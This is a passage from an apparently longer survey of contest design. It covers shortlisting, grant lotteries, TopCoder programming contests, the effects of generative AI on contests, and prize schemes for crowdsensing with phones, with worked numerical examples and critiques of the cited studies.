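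The lobbying game explains this number. When the pool is very large, all the finalists have nearly the highest possible skill and know that their rivals do too, so they behave almost like equal bidders with known values. The best of m such bids averages m/(2m − 1) of the prize, which is 2/3 with two finalists and approaches 1/2 as the number of finalists grows. A large open contest also produces a best bid of about 1/2 of the prize, and dividing 2/3 by 1/2 gives 4/3.

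Shortlisting does not change the average total quality. Fewer people work, but each works harder because the rivals are stronger, and with proportional costs these effects cancel exactly. The best entry is better on average because the same total is concentrated in fewer entries.

The gain from a shortlist is smaller in smaller pools. With evenly spread skills, the best entry averages 0.458 when two finalists are chosen from five registrants, compared with 0.400 when all five compete. With ten registrants, the averages are 0.553 and 0.450. Two finalists are best for a pool of any size when skills are evenly spread, but Liu, Li and colleagues also found a skill distribution for which a longer shortlist is better for a small pool.

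The assumption that the organiser can rank skills beforehand is a strong one. Liu, Li and colleagues tested it by giving random noise a 40% weight in the organiser's skill estimates. In simulations with three skill distributions, choosing two finalists still produced better winning entries than an open contest. Past ratings might be that accurate for a site's regular users, but newcomers have no ratings.

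The model also leaves out luck. A client who picks two finalists for a logo contest will probably get two carefully finished drawings, but will lose the ideas that the other designers might have had. Terwiesch and Xu's argument for open entry applies to tasks like this. Shortlisting therefore makes more sense when skill predicts quality well, as with a routine programming job, than when the client is looking for an unexpected idea.

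An organiser who values variety can leave entry open and reduce the reading instead. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a study by Kireyev and colleagues of 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions. They combined ratings from experts and a language model to predict which ideas a sponsor would choose. Reading submissions in the predicted order would have uncovered all the sponsors' finalists after 28.4% fewer submissions than reading them in order of the experts' average score. Most of the improvement came from giving more weight to experts whose taste matched the sponsor's, and little came from the language model.

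The ease of producing work with AI may also affect how large the prizes should be. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues for larger and more unequal prizes even when the task becomes easier, because entrants will otherwise use low-effort routine work to score well on whatever the organiser measures. In its model, when prizes are more unequal, fewer people do this and average performance rises. The paper does not work out which prizes would be worth their cost to the organiser.

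### Very large contests

In some contests, such as university admissions and research grants, thousands of people compete for many equal prizes. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) models these contests with a continuous mass of entrants, a fixed share of whom can win. The organiser wants the largest total effort, including the losers' effort.

If entrants are identical, costs are convex and the organiser can measure effort exactly, the best rule is a lottery among everyone who reaches a set standard. Suppose a grant is worth $10,000 to each applicant, a fifth of applicants can win, and effort x costs x² dollars. In a lottery, each qualified applicant has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $2,000. The organiser can set the standard at an effort of about 45, which costs $2,000, and everyone will meet it. If the grants go to the best performers instead, competition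 drives a fifth of applicants to an effort of 100, which costs $10,000, and the rest do nothing, so average effort is only 20.

An organiser like Netflix should not copy this rule, because in the same example the best entry is 100 when the strongest performers win and only 45 with the lottery.

The case for a lottery weakens when the organiser measures performance less precisely. This is surprising, because funders usually defend lotteries as a fair way to choose between proposals they cannot rank. For some of its grants, the British Academy draws lots among the proposals that meet a quality threshold. In the model, precise measurement makes competition so intense that some people drop out, and a lottery keeps them in by making extra effort less rewarding. When measurement is noisy, extra effort already brings less reward, so the organiser should give the prizes to the best performers.

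Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose 60.4% in a year, which observers have linked to AI writing tools. Valvassori Bolgè models effort as a burden on applicants and leaves the case where that burden is almost zero to later research. If a good proposal takes almost no effort to write, meeting a quality threshold no longer shows that an applicant has worked for the grant.

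## Software contests on TopCoder

On Taskcn, a larger reward seemed to attract better translators but not to make the same people work harder. Effort is easier to judge on the programming site TopCoder, because the company scores every entry on a fixed scale and publishes a skill rating for each competitor.

### How the contests worked

TopCoder sold software to companies and held contests to get it written. Archak (2010), in *Money, Glory and Cheap Talk*, describes the procedure. The company divided an application into small components, such as an address book. It ran one contest to design each component and another to code the winning design. Entrants had about a week. Three reviewers graded each entry out of 100, and an entry needed at least 75 to win money. The runner-up received half as much as the winner. First prizes for designs averaged $706, and the typical design contest drew only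 two entries. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported in 2008 that TopCoder also gave cash awards for reliability and consistently good work.

Programmers could see who else had registered for a contest and look up each person's rating and record. Nobody received a score before the deadline, so contestants had to decide how hard to work without knowing how good the rival entries were. This is close to a sealed-bid auction in which the bidders know a lot about one another.

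TopCoder also ran algorithm contests, in which several hundred programmers spent 75 minutes on three puzzles. The company divided the programmers into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, and software scored their answers for correctness and speed. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that only about a third of these contests paid cash. Programmers had other reasons to do well, since companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating.

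### Larger prizes and stronger rivals

Archak collected data on 1,966 design contests and 1,722 coding contests held between 2003 and 2009. In a simple comparison of design entries, an extra $1,000 in prize money goes with only two more points of quality. This understates the effect, because TopCoder probably paid more for harder projects, where scores were lower. To correct for this, Archak used the average prize in other recent contests to predict each contest's prize, and related quality to the predicted prize. By this estimate, an extra $1,000 adds 6 to 10 points. Prizes rarely differed by that much, and a more typical difference of $320 would add two or three points.

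Unlike on Taskcn, the benefit of a larger prize remains when the same person's entries are compared, at 6.4 points per $1,000 (95% interval about 1 to 12). This supports the all-pay model's prediction that the same person works harder for a larger prize. But the prizes were not assigned at random, and Archak's correction assumes that prizes in other contests do not directly affect an entry's quality. In DiPalantino and Vojnovic's model they would, because better prizes elsewhere draw strong entrants away.

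Programmers also did better work against stronger opponents. When the highest-rated opponent had 1,000 more rating points (the average rating was about 1,400), a programmer's entry scored 6 to 9 points higher, about as much as an extra $1,000 would add. The effect was similar for favourites and underdogs.

The lobbying game predicts this only for favourites, because a stronger favourite discourages its rival. The underdogs' behaviour is closer to Kirkegaard's result for private values, where both bidders at first spend more when one of them becomes stronger. However, Archak's data may omit some discouragement, because programmers who gave up submitted nothing and have no score. Reputation could also explain part of the effect. Ratings depended on relative performance, so beating a strong opponent may have brought benefits beyond the prize.

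Archak also tested whether people with high ratings work harder to keep them. Highly rated programmers did much better work, but this seems to reflect lasting differences between people, because a programmer's next entry did not improve significantly after their rating rose. Highly rated programmers may be more skilled, or they may always have cared more about their standing, but the data don't show which.

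### Registering early to keep rivals away

In the model of a single contest, the entrants are fixed, but TopCoder's programmers could influence who entered. Registration was public and did not require anyone to submit work. A strong programmer could therefore register early and hope that others would choose a different contest.

Strong programmers tended to register first. In contests with two rated entrants, the higher-rated one registered first 60% of the time. The highest-rated entrant registered first 52% of the time with three entrants and 47% with four, compared with the 33% and 25% expected by chance.

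Later registrants seem to have avoided highly rated coders who had already registered. For each extra point in the highest rating among those already registered, the next person's rating was about half a point lower. Archak estimates that in a contest with a $1,000 first prize, this deterrence was worth about $95 more to someone rated 2,200 than to someone rated 1,500.

That estimate may be too high because Archak measured each rating against the average for its own contest. In a contest with few entrants, a rating above that average tends, arithmetically, to be followed by lower ones, even if nobody is deterred. This problem does not affect the evidence that strong programmers registered first.

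Deterrence is consistent with the lobbying game, where weaker contenders stay out because they know who the stronger ones are. Deterrence may also help clients. Archak suggests that public registration helps programmers spread out across contests, so that fewer contests get no entrants by chance, and recommends that other sites consider it. He did not measure the effect on clients, who may lose a second strong entry when one programmer deters another.

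### More rivals in the same room

Algorithm contests provide better evidence on the effect of the number of rivals, because people worked on the same problem at the same time in rooms of different sizes. Room sizes varied mainly because sign-ups did not divide evenly into groups of 20 and some people failed to turn up. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani used results from 2001 to 2007. Each of their 9,661 observations covers one room's work on one problem, and almost all rooms had between 15 and 20 people. They adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room.

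They expected extra rivals to be more useful when it was unclear how to solve a problem, and measured this uncertainty by the number of fields the problem drew on. In one problem, contestants had to work out how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length out from the edge of a table. This required one standard piece of mathematics, and 82% of the submissions were correct. Another problem, about passing and shooting in basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

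The table shows how many points each additional competitor added to or took from the scores in a room. The average score was 283.

| Type of problem | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

More competition lowered the average score on both types of problem, though by much less on problems that drew on several fields. The best score fell on single-field problems and rose slightly, by 2.2 points, on multi-field ones. The difference between the two types is statistically significant, but judging by the reported standard errors, that rise could be due to chance.

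The figures for the best score also warrant some caution because the average winning score in the paper's summary statistics is only 30 points above the average of all scores. That gap is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of 300 for individual scores.

The all-pay model predicts the fall in the average score. If skills are private and evenly spread, going from 15 entrants to 20 should lower the average entry by 22%, but on TopCoder it fell by about 8%. The results for the best score are more relevant to Terwiesch and Xu's argument that extra entrants help most when nobody knows which approach will work. In the all-pay model, a larger field improves the best entry because it is more likely to include someone very skilled, and Boudreau and colleagues removed that benefit by adjusting for skill.

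Cash prizes cannot explain why people did worse in larger rooms. In contests without cash prizes, each extra competitor lowered the average score by 5.7 points, slightly more than in the full sample. Ratings are also an unlikely explanation, because TopCoder rated each person against everyone who had worked on the same problems, regardless of room. But winning a room brought public recognition, which TopCoder's chief technology officer said its top members cared about intensely. The model can count this recognition as part of the prize.

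### Who works harder in a larger field

In the private-skills model, extra rivals discourage most entrants but lead the most skilled to work harder. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) tested this prediction in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, using TopCoder algorithm contests with cash prizes from 2005 to 2007. Their data cover 2,775 programmers in 755 rooms. TopCoder assigned programmers to rooms at random, so the study measures the effect of having more rivals, not stronger ones.

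The main comparison is between rooms of 17 and 19 programmers. The least skilled programmers scored about the same in both. Those in the middle scored lower in the larger rooms, while those at the very top scored higher. Only about 5% of the observations came from skill levels at which extra competition raised scores.

The model predicts this pattern. The researchers also fitted the model's bidding formula to the scores, and it explained 33% of the variation, as much as a flexible curve that assumed no theory. Skills were not fully private, since people could look up the ratings of everyone in their room, but ratings were only a rough guide to how well someone would do on a particular problem.

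To fit the data this well, the formula had to allow for rewards other than money. Only the top two in each room won cash, an average of $110 each. In the fitted model, finishing tenth is worth 37% as much as finishing first, and programmers produce about 138 points of work, half the average score, even with no reward for rank. Boudreau and colleagues take this as evidence that non-monetary rewards matter.

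They also used the fitted model to simulate other contest rules. Increasing room size from 14 to 25 would lower the average score by 41 points and raise the highest by 386. The second figure is doubtful because it implies a gain of 35 points per extra rival, whereas the 2011 study found no significant change in actual winning scores. The simulated scores cover three problems and those in the 2011 study cover one, but that explains only part of the gap. The simulation also depends heavily on the few programmers with the highest ratings, and it extends to room sizes that the data do not include.

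Another simulation divided programmers into more groups by skill. Those near the top of a new group would work harder because they would have a better chance of winning, while those near the bottom would do less because they would no longer have weaker rivals to stay ahead of.

### Choosing to compete

If some people enjoy competing, a contest should get more work from those who choose it. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, tested this in a ten-day TopCoder contest to write software that selects the contents of a medical kit for NASA space missions. The 1,040 participants worked in rooms of 20. In some rooms everyone competed alone, and in others four teams of five competed against each other.

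The researchers ranked the participants by skill rating and paired neighbors. They asked one randomly chosen member of each pair whether they would rather compete alone or in a team. Both members then competed in the setting that person preferred, regardless of the partner's preference. People with no clear preference joined teams. The table shows the average number of hours participants reported working.

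| Setting | Assigned by preference | Assigned regardless of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 14.9 | 6.6 |
| Competing in a team | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Among people competing alone, those who had asked to do so worked 8.3 hours longer than equally skilled people who had not. Offering a room $1,000 in prizes, shared among the top five, added about nine hours. Matching people to the setting they preferred increased their hours almost as much as the prize money did.

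The all-pay model can account for this if enjoyment lowers the cost of effort, which has the same effect as higher skill. But a rating then measures only part of skill as defined in the model, and two people with equal ratings may put in very different amounts of work.

In *Comment on "The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers"*, Cockburn (2012) pointed out that people may misreport their hours and that employers care more about output than effort. He also worried that some of the many participants who worked less than an hour may have dropped out because they disliked their setting. Submission counts do not rely on self-reports, and among people competing alone, those who had chosen to do so also made more submissions (3.8 compared with 2.0). In a later paper on the experiment, *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) report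 that performance also doubled and that the extra hours explain the whole difference.

Asking people what they wanted may itself have made them work harder. About half of those asked preferred to compete alone, so about half of the partners presumably did too. If only the preference mattered, that half would also have worked 14.9 hours on average, and the average for all partners would have been about 7.5 hours even if the other half did no work. The actual average was 6.6 hours. The gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that preference explains the whole effect.

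Boudreau and Lakhani looked for an effect of the question among people with no clear preference and found none, but the margin of error on that estimate is between eight and nine hours in either direction, as large as the effect they wanted to explain.

### Contests since generative AI

The TopCoder results suggest that most entrants will do less work as the number of competitors in a contest grows. That number has grown on Kaggle and Freelancer since ChatGPT appeared, but the figures from Liu, Li and colleagues do not show that ChatGPT caused the growth.

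*Threatened by AI* examined how designers on a crowdsourcing site responded when the site introduced an AI design system. Successful designers submitted more designs per contest, and their designs became more complex and more emotionally expressive. Unsuccessful designers entered more contests, but the quality of their work did not change. The successful designers responded like TopCoder's best programmers, who worked harder when they faced more rivals. Unlike TopCoder's middling programmers, the unsuccessful designers did not do worse work, but they may have put less hope in any single contest. Complexity and emotional content are imperfect measures of quality, since a client may want a simple logo.

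AI could also change what a contest reveals about its entrants. *Performance Manipulation* used a language model to count the creative and routine techniques in nearly 1,500 Kaggle scripts written before ChatGPT. Creative techniques depend on the entrant's expertise, while routine ones include trying many settings of a standard method. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine techniques. The stronger contestants' models also scored about 4% higher on a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

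In the paper's theoretical model, AI makes routine work more productive. If routine work becomes productive enough, everyone relies on it, and results no longer show who is skilled. The Kaggle data cannot be used to test this because they predate the change. If results stopped showing skill on a site like TopCoder, a high rating would be worth less to an employer, and programmers would lose one of their reasons to enter contests without cash prizes.

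Organisers can also use AI to produce their own entries. In *The Crowdless Future*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues ran a contest for business ideas about reusing materials and had GPT-4 generate competing proposals. The 145 evaluators rated the human and AI proposals as comparable in quality. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so an organiser with a similar task may already have a good entry before anyone else submits one. Human entrants would then be in a similar position to those on Taskcn, where planted translations discouraged people from competing. On the design site 99designs, clients can decide whether to allow AI-generated work, and designers must declare any they use.

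If good entries become easier to produce, organisers may rely more on entrants' reputations to choose between them. Ye and Koh (2025), in *Idea Evaluation Bias and Debiasing in Crowdsourcing Contests*, found that organisers already favour ideas from people who appear highly able, though those ideas are not necessarily better. A good reputation can therefore help someone win without better work, whereas in the all-pay model only the quality of the entry counts. The automatic scoring in TopCoder's algorithm contests avoids this bias, but a client choosing a logo or a business idea cannot score entries this way.

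## Paying phone users to collect sensor data

A city that wants a noise map can install microphones on hundreds of streets or ask residents to record the noise with their phones. Researchers call the second approach crowdsensing or participatory sensing. *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (Restuccia, Das and Payton, 2015) describes how such a campaign runs. The organiser announces a task, such as reporting the traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge by 5 p.m. An app on each user's phone then collects the readings and sends them to a central server. Other campaigns measure air pollution or compare grocery prices, and many need data for weeks or months.

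Taking part uses battery, mobile data and time, and it can reveal where a person has been. Many users get nothing from the finished map. Restuccia and colleagues warn that privacy worries may keep people away however much the organiser pays.

### Promising data or simply sending it

Many proposed payment schemes are reverse auctions. Users say how much they want for doing a task, and the organiser hires the cheapest. The others do no work and lose nothing.

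*Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2017) points out two weaknesses. A user may win by promising a week's readings and then not deliver them. Users with high costs may lose repeatedly and leave, which lets those who remain charge more. One remedy for the second weakness is to give users a credit for each consecutive loss, which counts when the organiser ranks the bids but not when it pays. With a credit of $1, someone who asks for $8 after three losses is ranked as if they had asked for $5, but still receives $8 if they win.

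Tie Luo, the lead author of that paper, and other colleagues had already proposed an all-pay auction. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (Luo et al., 2016), participants collect data straight away, and the organiser gives a prize to whoever contributed most. The data itself is the bid, so nobody has to enforce a promise. Users also skip a separate bidding stage, which matters when the task takes only a few minutes. *Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing* adds that users can't gain by lying about their costs, since the organiser rewards only contributions it can observe.

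The organiser can count the readings a user sends but can't always tell whether they are any good. A phone left in a drawer still produces noise readings, much as translation software produced most of the entries on Taskcn. The all-pay rule also moves the risk to users because, unlike in a reverse auction, they use up battery charge even if they lose.

### A prize that depends on the winner's contribution

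With a fixed prize, a user who is confident of winning has no reason to collect more data than it takes to stay ahead. Luo and his colleagues therefore make the prize depend on how much the winner contributes, and the organiser announces the prize for each possible contribution in advance.

To choose this rule, the organiser first decides how much data it wants from each user, then finds the prizes that will lead users to supply it. Suppose users' skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let x be the value of a user's data to the organiser, with all amounts in units of $100. Assume that collecting the data costs a user with skill v an amount x²/v, so each further reading costs more than the last.

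As in the earlier contests, expected profit must rise with skill as fast as the cost of supplying the same data falls, here at the rate x²/v². The organiser has to cover both the user's cost and this profit. If it asks for more data at skill v, it must also leave more profit to everyone with higher skill, a share 1 − F(v) of all users. Averaged over all users, its net gain from someone with skill v is

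x − x²/v − ((1 − F(v))/f(v)) · x²/v².

For evenly spread skills this simplifies to x − x²/v², which is largest when x = v²/2. A user with skill v then has a cost of v³/4 and must earn a profit of v³/12, so the organiser has to pay them v³/3 on average. With two users, someone with skill v wins with probability v, so the prize must be v²/3, which is 2x/3.

So the organiser should pay the winner two thirds of what their data is worth. The most skilled user then supplies $50 worth of data at a cost of $25 and wins $33. A user with skill 0.5 supplies $12.50 worth at a cost of about $3, and has an even chance of winning $8. The organiser makes $16.67 on average, compared with $12.50 from the best fixed prize.

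The best variable prize is always at least as profitable as the best fixed one, because a fixed prize is one of the rules the organiser could choose. Luo, Tan and Xia compared the two in *Profit-Maximizing Incentive for Participatory Sensing* (2014) and found a higher profit with the variable prize. The proofs in the appendix to the 2016 paper by Luo, Das and colleagues cover slightly risk-averse users and campaigns where nobody knows how many people will take part. They also show that everyone who contributes gains on average.

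In the 2016 paper's evaluation, users also earned more, but that doesn't always happen. In the example with two users, their expected earnings total $4.17 under the variable prize and $6.25 under the best fixed prize. The most skilled users gain from the switch to a variable prize, but someone with skill 0.5 earns $1 instead of $3.

### What the rule promises in a larger crowd

*Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the best prize in this example for any number of users. The table applies this formula and compares the organiser's profit with the profit from the best fixed prize.

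| Users | Profit, best fixed prize | Profit, variable prize | Prize if the winner has skill 1 | Prize if the winner has skill 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.50 | $16.67 | $33 | $8 |
| 4 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33 | $33 |
| 10 | $62.50 | $83.33 | $33 | $2,133 |
| 20 | $78.51 | $166.67 | $33 | $2.2 million |

With the variable prize, profit rises by $8.33 for every extra user, whereas with a fixed prize it levels off below $100 because weaker users give up as the crowd grows. Luo and colleagues present the steady growth under the variable prize as a major advantage of their design. They proved that the amount each user should contribute does not depend on the number of rivals.

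But this can require very large prizes, as the last column shows. A user with skill 0.5 should contribute $12.50 worth of data regardless of the number of users, and needs expected winnings of $4.17 to do so. Among 20 users, that person wins about once in 524,000 contests, so the prize has to be over $2 million. The best prize doesn't depend on the winner's contribution when there are four users, but with more than four it increases as the winner's contribution decreases.

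Few people would believe that a city would pay millions for noise readings worth $12.50. The rule is also risky for an organiser that misjudges how many people will take part. If 20 people register and only one sends data, that person can win a very large prize for sending almost nothing. The 2016 version reduces this risk by allowing for uncertainty about the number of participants. A weak user who is sometimes the only participant wins more often, and so needs a smaller prize as an incentive.

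### A different prize for each participant

Some users may be known to be stronger than others. A taxi driver who is on the road all day can probably collect more traffic data than someone who drives to work. In a contest with a fixed prize, the taxi driver would expect to win easily and so would make less effort.

*Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* deals with this by announcing a separate prize rule for each person. In its example, the first user's skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second user has no skill at all half the time, and otherwise draws a skill in the same way as the first. The best rules are

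- first user: 2s³ / (3(s + 1)), where s = √(2x)
- second user: 2x/3

(in units of $100, if a dollar of prize money costs the organiser a dollar). If the winner's data is worth $32, the first user would receive $19 and the second $21.

Both users still contribute v²/2, and they receive the same average payment for the same contribution. The first user's prize is smaller only because that user faces a weak rival and so wins more often. For example, a user with skill 0.8 supplies $32 worth of data. At that skill, the first user wins 90% of the time and the second wins 80%, but each receives about $17 on average.

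By the paper's formulas, tailored prizes earn the organiser $12.50 on average in this example, compared with about $3.90 for the best single fixed prize. The advantage looks larger in the paper's own comparison because it sets the fixed prize at one arbitrary level. The paper proves its results on prize rules and contributions, but calculates the comparison for a few chosen distributions.

To tailor prizes, the organiser needs to know how skilled each person is likely to be. Luo and colleagues suggest estimating this from past contributions. Users who understood the scheme might then hold back at first, since a weak record brings a larger prize for the same work. The organiser also has to identify everyone and track them over time, which adds to the loss of privacy that already puts people off. Another of Luo's papers acknowledges that identifying participants this way may raise privacy concerns.

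### Giving weaker users a chance to win

*Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2017) argues against using the all-pay auction because it discourages weaker users. When everyone knows how much each user values the prize, only the two strongest bid, but a traffic map needs data from the others too. The paper therefore proposes the raffle form of the Tullock contest, where a user's chance of winning equals their share of all the data contributed.

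The prize again depends on the winner's contribution. Each user has a cost factor c, which they alone know, and contributing x costs them c · h(x). If a unit of data is worth ν to the organiser, it should aim for contributions that satisfy

h′(x) = ν / (c + F(c)/f(c)),

where F and f now describe the spread of cost factors. The left side is how fast the burden grows as a user supplies more. In the denominator, c is the user's own cost and F(c)/f(c) reflects the extra profit that goes to everyone with lower costs.

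The organiser then divides each user's required average payment by their chance of winning to get the prize:

prize = (c · h(x) + expected profit) / chance of winning.

The paper's main example has two users, h(x) = x², and cost factors spread evenly between 1 and 2. With ν = 1, a user with cost factor c contributes 1/(4c − 2). The table shows the result in dollars, again with one unit worth $100. The last two columns show how an all-pay auction could produce the same contributions.

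| Cost factor | Data contributed | Average payment | Chance of winning, Tullock | Prize, Tullock | Chance of winning, all-pay | Prize, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $50 | $33.30 | 65% | $51 | 100% | $33 |
| 1.5 | $25 | $11.50 | 49% | $23 | 50% | $23 |
| 1.9 | $18 | $6.40 | 41% | $16 | 10% | $64 |

The contributions are identical because the formula for x doesn't depend on how the contest picks its winner. The equations in the appendix to the 2016 all-pay paper reduce to the same formula when users are indifferent to risk and their number is known. With the best prizes, the organiser therefore earns about $27.50 from either contest. The Tullock contest is more practical, though, because users with costs near the top of the range still win about 40% of the time, so the organiser doesn't have to promise them a huge sum.

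*Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests* compares its design only with a Tullock contest that has the best possible fixed prize. It reports 3.5 times the profit and seven to nine times the users' combined earnings. The profit formula contains an extra term, and without it the profit ratio is about 3.2 ($27.50 against $8.50). These figures come from numerical calculations.

An ordinary all-pay auction with the best fixed prize would earn about $26.60 in the same example. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from the weakness of the fixed-prize Tullock contest, in which users have less reason to work hard because extra data improves their odds only a little. Luo and colleagues say that neither kind of contest always produces more data in total. They argue instead that the Tullock contest is worth using because it draws in more people.

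### The same data without a contest

The organiser could more simply publish the column of average payments as a price list and pay every user for what they send, so that $50 worth of data earns $33.30 and $25 worth earns $11.50. Users who are indifferent to risk care only about the average payment, so they would make the same contribution as in either contest. The organiser's average cost would also be the same.

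This works because the organiser in these models adds up the contributions. The value of one person's data doesn't depend on what anyone else sends, so their pay doesn't have to either. A price list also avoids million-dollar promises and spares users the risk of working for nothing, which should make it easier to recruit people who dislike risk.

A contest is more useful when the organiser can tell which contribution is best but can't put a value on each, as with logo designs. It also helps an organiser with a fixed budget, because a single fixed prize costs the same however much data arrives. If the prize varies with the winner's contribution, the cost is no longer fixed.

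### Why coverage needs many contributors

For a noise map, even adding up the contributions overstates how well a contest works. The thousandth reading from one street is worth very little, while the first reading from an unmeasured street may be worth a lot. A city needs readings from many streets to make a map, whereas Netflix could use one excellent algorithm and discard the rest.

Suppose ten users live in ten different districts and the organiser has $1,000. Their skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each user's costs are proportional to the amount of data they supply, and the smallest useful contribution is 0.01 on the scale of the earlier private-skills contests. In an all-pay auction with a $1,000 prize, only users with skill above about 0.64 contribute that much, so the map covers 3.6 districts on average. If the organiser instead offers $100 to anyone who supplies 0.01, everyone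 with skill above 0.1 accepts. On average, the map then covers nine districts and costs $900.

The auction produces far more data, with an average total of 0.82 compared with 0.09. But most of it comes from a few highly skilled users and describes the places where they happen to be.

*Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing* suggests several ways to keep weaker users in an all-pay campaign. The organiser can offer several prizes, run shorter rounds, count a user's contributions from earlier rounds they lost, or raise a user's chance of winning after each loss. The suggestions come from reasoning about dropouts rather than from a trial, and none of them pays extra for a reading from an area that has no readings yet.

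A reverse auction can do that directly. Luo and colleagues describe one that chooses users by location and cost, and hires each of them often enough that they don't drop out. Its disadvantage, which all-pay auctions avoid, is that the people it hires may not deliver the data.

Some campaigns don't need to pay cash. Restuccia, Das and Payton describe LiveCompare, an app for comparing grocery prices. A shopper photographs a price tag and in return sees what nearby shops charge for the same product. Each photograph adds a price to the database, and every user who contributes one gets this information without having to outperform others.

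### Evidence from real phone users

The case for all-pay and Tullock contests in phone sensing rests almost entirely on proofs and numerical examples. Few trials seem to have compared a competitive prize with a fixed payment, a lottery or a reverse auction among people collecting data with their own phones. In 2015, Restuccia, Das and Payton found only three sensing applications that had made incentives a central part of their design.

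Restuccia, Ferraro and colleagues (2018), in *IncentMe*, simulated reverse auctions for traffic monitoring using the recorded routes of taxis in San Francisco, Rome and Beijing. Their auctions recruited participants 30% more efficiently than earlier designs. The recorded routes make the simulations more realistic about where people go, which matters because users can only report on streets they pass through. But no drivers bid in the auctions, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how drivers would respond to the payments.

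*The Accuracy-Privacy Tradeoff of Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017), a review of payment schemes, reports that a scheme with hidden payments was the least effective. Users in an all-pay contest might also be put off by not knowing what they will earn, but the finding does not test this, because these users know the rules and are unsure only whether they will win.

The best-known success with real participants was a search, not a sensor campaign. In 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA placed ten red balloons around the continental United States and challenged teams to find them all. Liu and Miao (2016), in *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems*, report that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did so in less than nine hours. They credit the team's recursive rewards, which also paid people for recruiting others who helped. The task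 needed observers in many places, and the scheme gave people a reason to recruit more helpers, who would be unwelcome rivals in an all-pay contest. The team did not test another scheme for comparison, so it is unclear how much of its success was due to the rewards.

Bidders in laboratory auctions overbid early on, which offers some indirect evidence of how phone users might behave. Users who did the same would give the organiser plenty of data in the first rounds and then have good reason to quit. A trial of only a few days could therefore make a contest look much better than it would over a campaign of several months.
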